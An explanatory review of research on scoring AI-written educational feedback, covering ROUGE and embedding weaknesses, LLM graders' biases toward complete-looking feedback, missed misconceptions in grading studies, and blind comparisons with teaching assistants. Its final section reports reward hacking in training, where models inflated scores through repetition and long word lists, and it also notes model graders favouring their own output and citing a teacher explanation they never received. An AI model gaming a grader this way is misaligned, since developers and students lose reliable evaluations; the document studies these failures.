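ROUGE is a family of word-overlap measures that researchers first used for summaries. Its simplest version compares single words, or unigrams. Precision is the share of words in the model's text that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's text, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose the reference feedback is "Particles move faster when water is heated" and the model writes "Particles move slower when water is heated". Each sentence has seven words, and six of them match. Precision and recall are both 6/7, so

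F1 = 2 × (6/7) × (6/7) / (6/7 + 6/7) = 6/7 ≈ 0.86.

The model's feedback to the student is the opposite of what the teacher said. "Warming speeds up the molecules" is correct but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

Other versions of ROUGE don't solve this. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, of which four out of six match, so the sentence with the opposite meaning still scores 0.67. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, and gives 0.86 again. The error lowers the score less in a longer comment. Two 50-word texts that differ only in "faster" and "slower" have a unigram F1 of 0.98.

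Recall alone is even easier to raise. A text that contains all seven reference words and 21 others has a recall of 1, although its precision is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.40.

Overlap scores also penalise good advice that the instructor did not give. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of 103 student project proposals, in which instructors often commented on only some of five aspects. A human assessor approved 90% of GPT-4's comments on the aspects the instructor had skipped. An overlap score would have counted most of that text against the model.

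### What embeddings and LLM graders correct

Embeddings deal with the paraphrase. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, **a** and **b**:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction. "Warming speeds up the molecules" should now get credit, since texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. But "faster" and "slower" appear in similar sentences, so the reversed advice can also score as close to the reference. ACTA, the medical grader that matches answers by similarity, at first often accepted a correct diagnosis mixed with wrong ones. Feedback that mixes sound and unsound advice poses the same problem.

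An LLM grader can notice that both sentences disagree, but it is less clear how reliably it does so with real feedback. The judges of programming feedback described earlier mostly overlooked invalid comments. Chen and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-4 judged feedback on 150 requests for programming help. Its agreement with human experts, measured by kappa, was 0.48 on whether the feedback named every problem, 0.40 on whether it avoided inventing problems, and 0.22 on whether it named at least one. GPT-4 was also more generous than the experts.

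In a newer test with OpenAI's o1, Chen and colleagues collected 360 pieces of feedback on students' explanations of short programs, 270 from nine teaching assistants and 90 from o1. Three of the researchers scored all of it without knowing who wrote it, and then o1 scored it with the same rubric. Agreement on the overall score (kappa) was 0.55–0.58 between the researchers but only 0.31–0.41 between o1 and each of them. The model rated its own feedback higher than the researchers did, and the teaching assistants' feedback lower. It may have recognised its own style or simply given higher scores to the qualities it tends to produce, but the experiment gave no evidence that it was responding to keywords.

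### Feedback that covers everything

*How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) compares how language models and learners evaluate feedback. In the study, 321 first-year high school students in Japan answered seven multiple-choice biology questions and rated the feedback they received. A language model had written 222 pieces of feedback, with six versions for each answer option. One version emphasised the keywords needed for the right answer, and another, called Coverage, presented all the necessary information. The other four gave an indirect hint, concrete steps, advanced material or encouragement.

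Students rated each piece of feedback on a three-point scale for six qualities, such as ease of understanding. Six models then rated the feedback. The table shows how many times a model's rating was at least one point above the students' average.

| Model | All six types | Coverage | Concrete steps | Encouragement | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65 | 29 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61 | 26 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
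| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89 | 32 | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 83 | 32 | 15 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL (32 billion) | 54 | 23 | 7 | 11 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion) | 20 | 11 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every model overrated Coverage most often. If the cases were spread evenly over the six types, keyword feedback would account for about 17% of them. Its share was 2–6% for five of the models and 25% for the smallest, which had only 20 cases. So completeness was the main surface feature that misled these models. They also tended to overrate feedback with arrows and symbols. The low shares for keyword feedback don't show that the models would avoid overrating empty keywords, because the keyword feedback was meant to help.

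Some models praised feedback for being "consistent with the teacher's explanation", which could not have been a true reason because nobody had given them a teacher's explanation.

The choice of measure also affects which model looks better here. In a first run, the researchers averaged the ratings for each combination of feedback type and quality. The smallest Qwen model's averages were off from the students' by 0.24 points, compared with 0.39 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 ranked the combinations much as the students did, with a correlation of 0.64, while the Qwen model's ranking was almost unrelated to theirs, with a correlation of 0.06.

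Students' ratings are also an imperfect measure of feedback, because a student may dislike a complete explanation that would have helped. The study did not measure learning.

### Omissions and misunderstandings

A comment can list everything an answer lacks and still miss its errors. For example, the invented answer about heating water would include every item on a checklist, even though it gets the change backwards.

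Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, looked for this weakness in 3,041 answers to 50 open-ended computer science questions at a Spanish university. The instructor had given each answer a grade from 0 to 10 and a comment. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did the same, working from the question and an ideal answer. By the usual standard they did well, since their grades correlated with the instructor's at 0.79–0.82. The comments were less alike:

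| The comment contains | Instructor | The three models |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 63.7% | 78–87% |
| Something missing | 77.7% | 60–89% |
| A misconception | 15.0% | 5–7% |
| A suggestion | 15.8% | 75–92% |

The instructor pointed out omissions about as often as the models did but flagged misconceptions more often. This gap was largest among answers that earned 0 to 2 points, where the instructor flagged a misconception in 31.5% of answers and the models did so in 5–7%. The models praised about half of these answers, while the instructor praised 22.6%.

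The researchers themselves sorted the comments by keyword. A comment counted as flagging a misconception if it contained a marker such as "incorrect" or "confus", so one that corrected a student without such a word could go uncounted. The instructor's comments were also about twice as long (59 words on average, against 23–28), which gave them more chances to include a marker. Length can't fully explain the differences, though, because the models' shorter comments contained far more suggestions. The researchers checked a sample by hand, but the exact percentages still deserve some caution.

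The models also gave separate scores for coverage and accuracy, for reasoning, and for terminology, as in an analytic rubric. These three scores correlated with one another at 0.82–0.99. For Qwen, the variance inflation factor of the coverage score was 44.6. This factor equals 1 / (1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of a score's variation that the other scores predict, so the other two predicted about 98% of the variation in the coverage score. A student would therefore have learned little more from all three scores than from one.

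Zhao and colleagues conclude that the separate scores mostly measure the same thing. That description is accurate, but the models may not be the only cause. Students who cover more may really reason better. The instructor gave only a single grade, so there are no human sub-scores for comparison. The study didn't test whether particular words raised any of the scores.

### Essay scores that match their comments

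Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found that a model's scores and comments can agree, as when a low score comes with a critical comment, which makes the grading look trustworthy even though both differ from what human raters value. Six GPT and Llama models, from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, scored 5,269 student essays and explained each score. The researchers then used a sentiment classifier to count praise and criticism of qualities such as organisation and grammar.

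Low scores generally came with more criticism and high scores with more praise, but no model's weighted kappa with the human raters exceeded 0.34. On the two sets of essays with two human raters, the raters' kappa with each other reached 0.72. The models avoided the ends of the scale, so they matched the human rank order somewhat better than their kappas indicate, with correlations of up to 0.57.

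Compared with people, the models gave higher scores to short, underdeveloped essays and lower scores to well-developed ones with small language errors. These differences involve length and spelling rather than keywords. Any grader that avoids extreme scores would show some of this pattern, since people usually give short essays low marks. But when the researchers read the essays with the largest disagreements, they found that the models often flagged minor errors that the human raters had overlooked.

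The match between score and comment is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each model produced both in one response and was told to justify the score. The experiments with invented dates and author labels showed that an explanation can fit a verdict without revealing what caused it.

### Readers who found model feedback as good

Feedback from models does well in several blind comparisons. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025) used six models to grade written answers in a bioinformatics course with 119 students. They randomly assigned each answer to a model, a teaching assistant, or a teaching assistant whose comments GPT-4o mini then reworded in ChatGPT's style. Students rated the feedback on 1,527 answers without knowing its source.

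Overall, they had no clear preference between the assistants and most of the models. They slightly preferred the largest Llama model and were more likely to rate feedback from an Nvidia model poorly. On correct answers, they tended to like model feedback a little more. Poličar and colleagues suggest length as a reason, because assistants often wrote just "ok" while the models explained why the answer was correct. On incorrect answers, where the assistants wrote longer feedback too, satisfaction was about equal.

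Chen and colleagues had experts judge the content of the feedback. Their rubric gives up to two points each for acknowledging what is right, identifying a flaw, guiding the student, not giving away the answer, and sounding natural. In the blind ratings, o1 averaged 8.50 out of 10, higher than seven of the nine assistants, whose averages ranged from 5.97 to 9.63. It was also more consistent, with 79% of its feedback scoring at least 8, compared with 62% of the assistants'. Length alone didn't earn a high score. The assistant who wrote the most averaged 83 words and scored 7.80, while another averaged 22 words and scored 8.23.

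The comparison slightly favours o1, because the researchers picked it from three models after a trial on 15 answers and based its instructions on a more finished version of the rubric than the teaching assistants saw. Even so, o1 beat most of the assistants in a blind test, so its feedback is clearly useful.

This may be compatible with the findings of Zhao and colleagues. Chen and colleagues told o1 to point out significant errors and misunderstandings, whereas the grading scheme in the Spanish data had scores for coverage, reasoning, terminology and transfer, but no separate field for misconceptions. The models may have written checklists partly because the scheme resembled one. Zhao and colleagues propose testing what happens when models are explicitly told to look for misconceptions.

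High ratings don't guarantee that students learn more. Chen and colleagues describe a trial in which 459 secondary school students received either feedback from GPT-3.5 on an essay or only a general instruction to revise it. Students who got the feedback rated it far more useful than the other group rated the instruction (Cohen's *d* of 1.19), and they revised their essays slightly better (0.19). On a new essay, the difference between the groups was 0.13 and not statistically significant.

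Students may also miss mistakes in the feedback. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined 2,389 comments that GPT-4 wrote on a mock statistics exam. About 7% contained an error, although GPT-4 had the correct solutions. The researchers counted anything that might mislead a beginner, so some of the errors were minor, but beginners are also the least able to spot them.

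### When the score becomes a reward

A gap in a scoring rule does more damage when developers train a model on the scores. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, including those that score well because of the gap.

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a request for a one-sentence restaurant review that uses the word "delicious" at least five times. A program that only counts the word would accept a review that says the food was "delicious, delicious, delicious" and so on to the end. This review is an illustration, not output from a training run. A rule that requires five uses would allow endless repetition but wouldn't encourage it, as a rule that rewarded every use would.

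Their remedy is a rubric with several criteria, such as coherence and informativeness, which an LLM grader checks one by one. The example also shows how easily a criterion is overlooked. The instruction was to write one sentence, but the review they present as the good answer, which names delicious soup, noodles and dumplings, has two.

Similar behaviour has appeared in real training. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model trained to name people's emotions and rewarded for matching the expected words. Synonyms did not lower the score, and each extra word was another chance of a match, so the model produced long lists of emotions. The researchers added a length penalty. One version multiplies the reward by the expected number of words divided by the number produced, so a response with eight words instead of two would keep a quarter of its reward.

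In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model wrote critiques of other models' responses and earned a reward for their similarity to human critiques. It wrote far too many critiques when the reward was recall, and eventually repeated the same ones when the reward was F1.

Repeating a criticism can raise the score. Suppose a person made two criticisms, and the model makes one that matches and one that doesn't. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the model states the matching criticism four times and each copy counts, precision rises to 4/5 and F1 to 0.62, although the critique contains nothing new. The researchers responded by instructing the similarity-scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

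Rubrics don't remove the problem entirely. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training a small Qwen model on rubric scores raised a measure of repeated phrases from 11.51 to 13.58. A version that changed the order of training and compared responses in pairs lowered it to 7.52. Some models trained on their own verdicts also inserted stray symbols into their stories.

The choice of grader also matters, and a grader's agreement with people only partly predicts how well the trained model will perform. Zhou and colleagues trained the same model with five different graders and tested the resulting models on 500 health questions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The grader that agreed least with experts (a kappa of 0.58) produced the weakest model, which scored 45.3. But two graders with the same kappa of 0.74 produced models that scored 48.9 and 56.6. The researchers don't explain the difference. One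 possible reason is that kappa describes a grader's errors on a fixed set of responses, whereas training keeps producing new responses and favours those the grader overrates.
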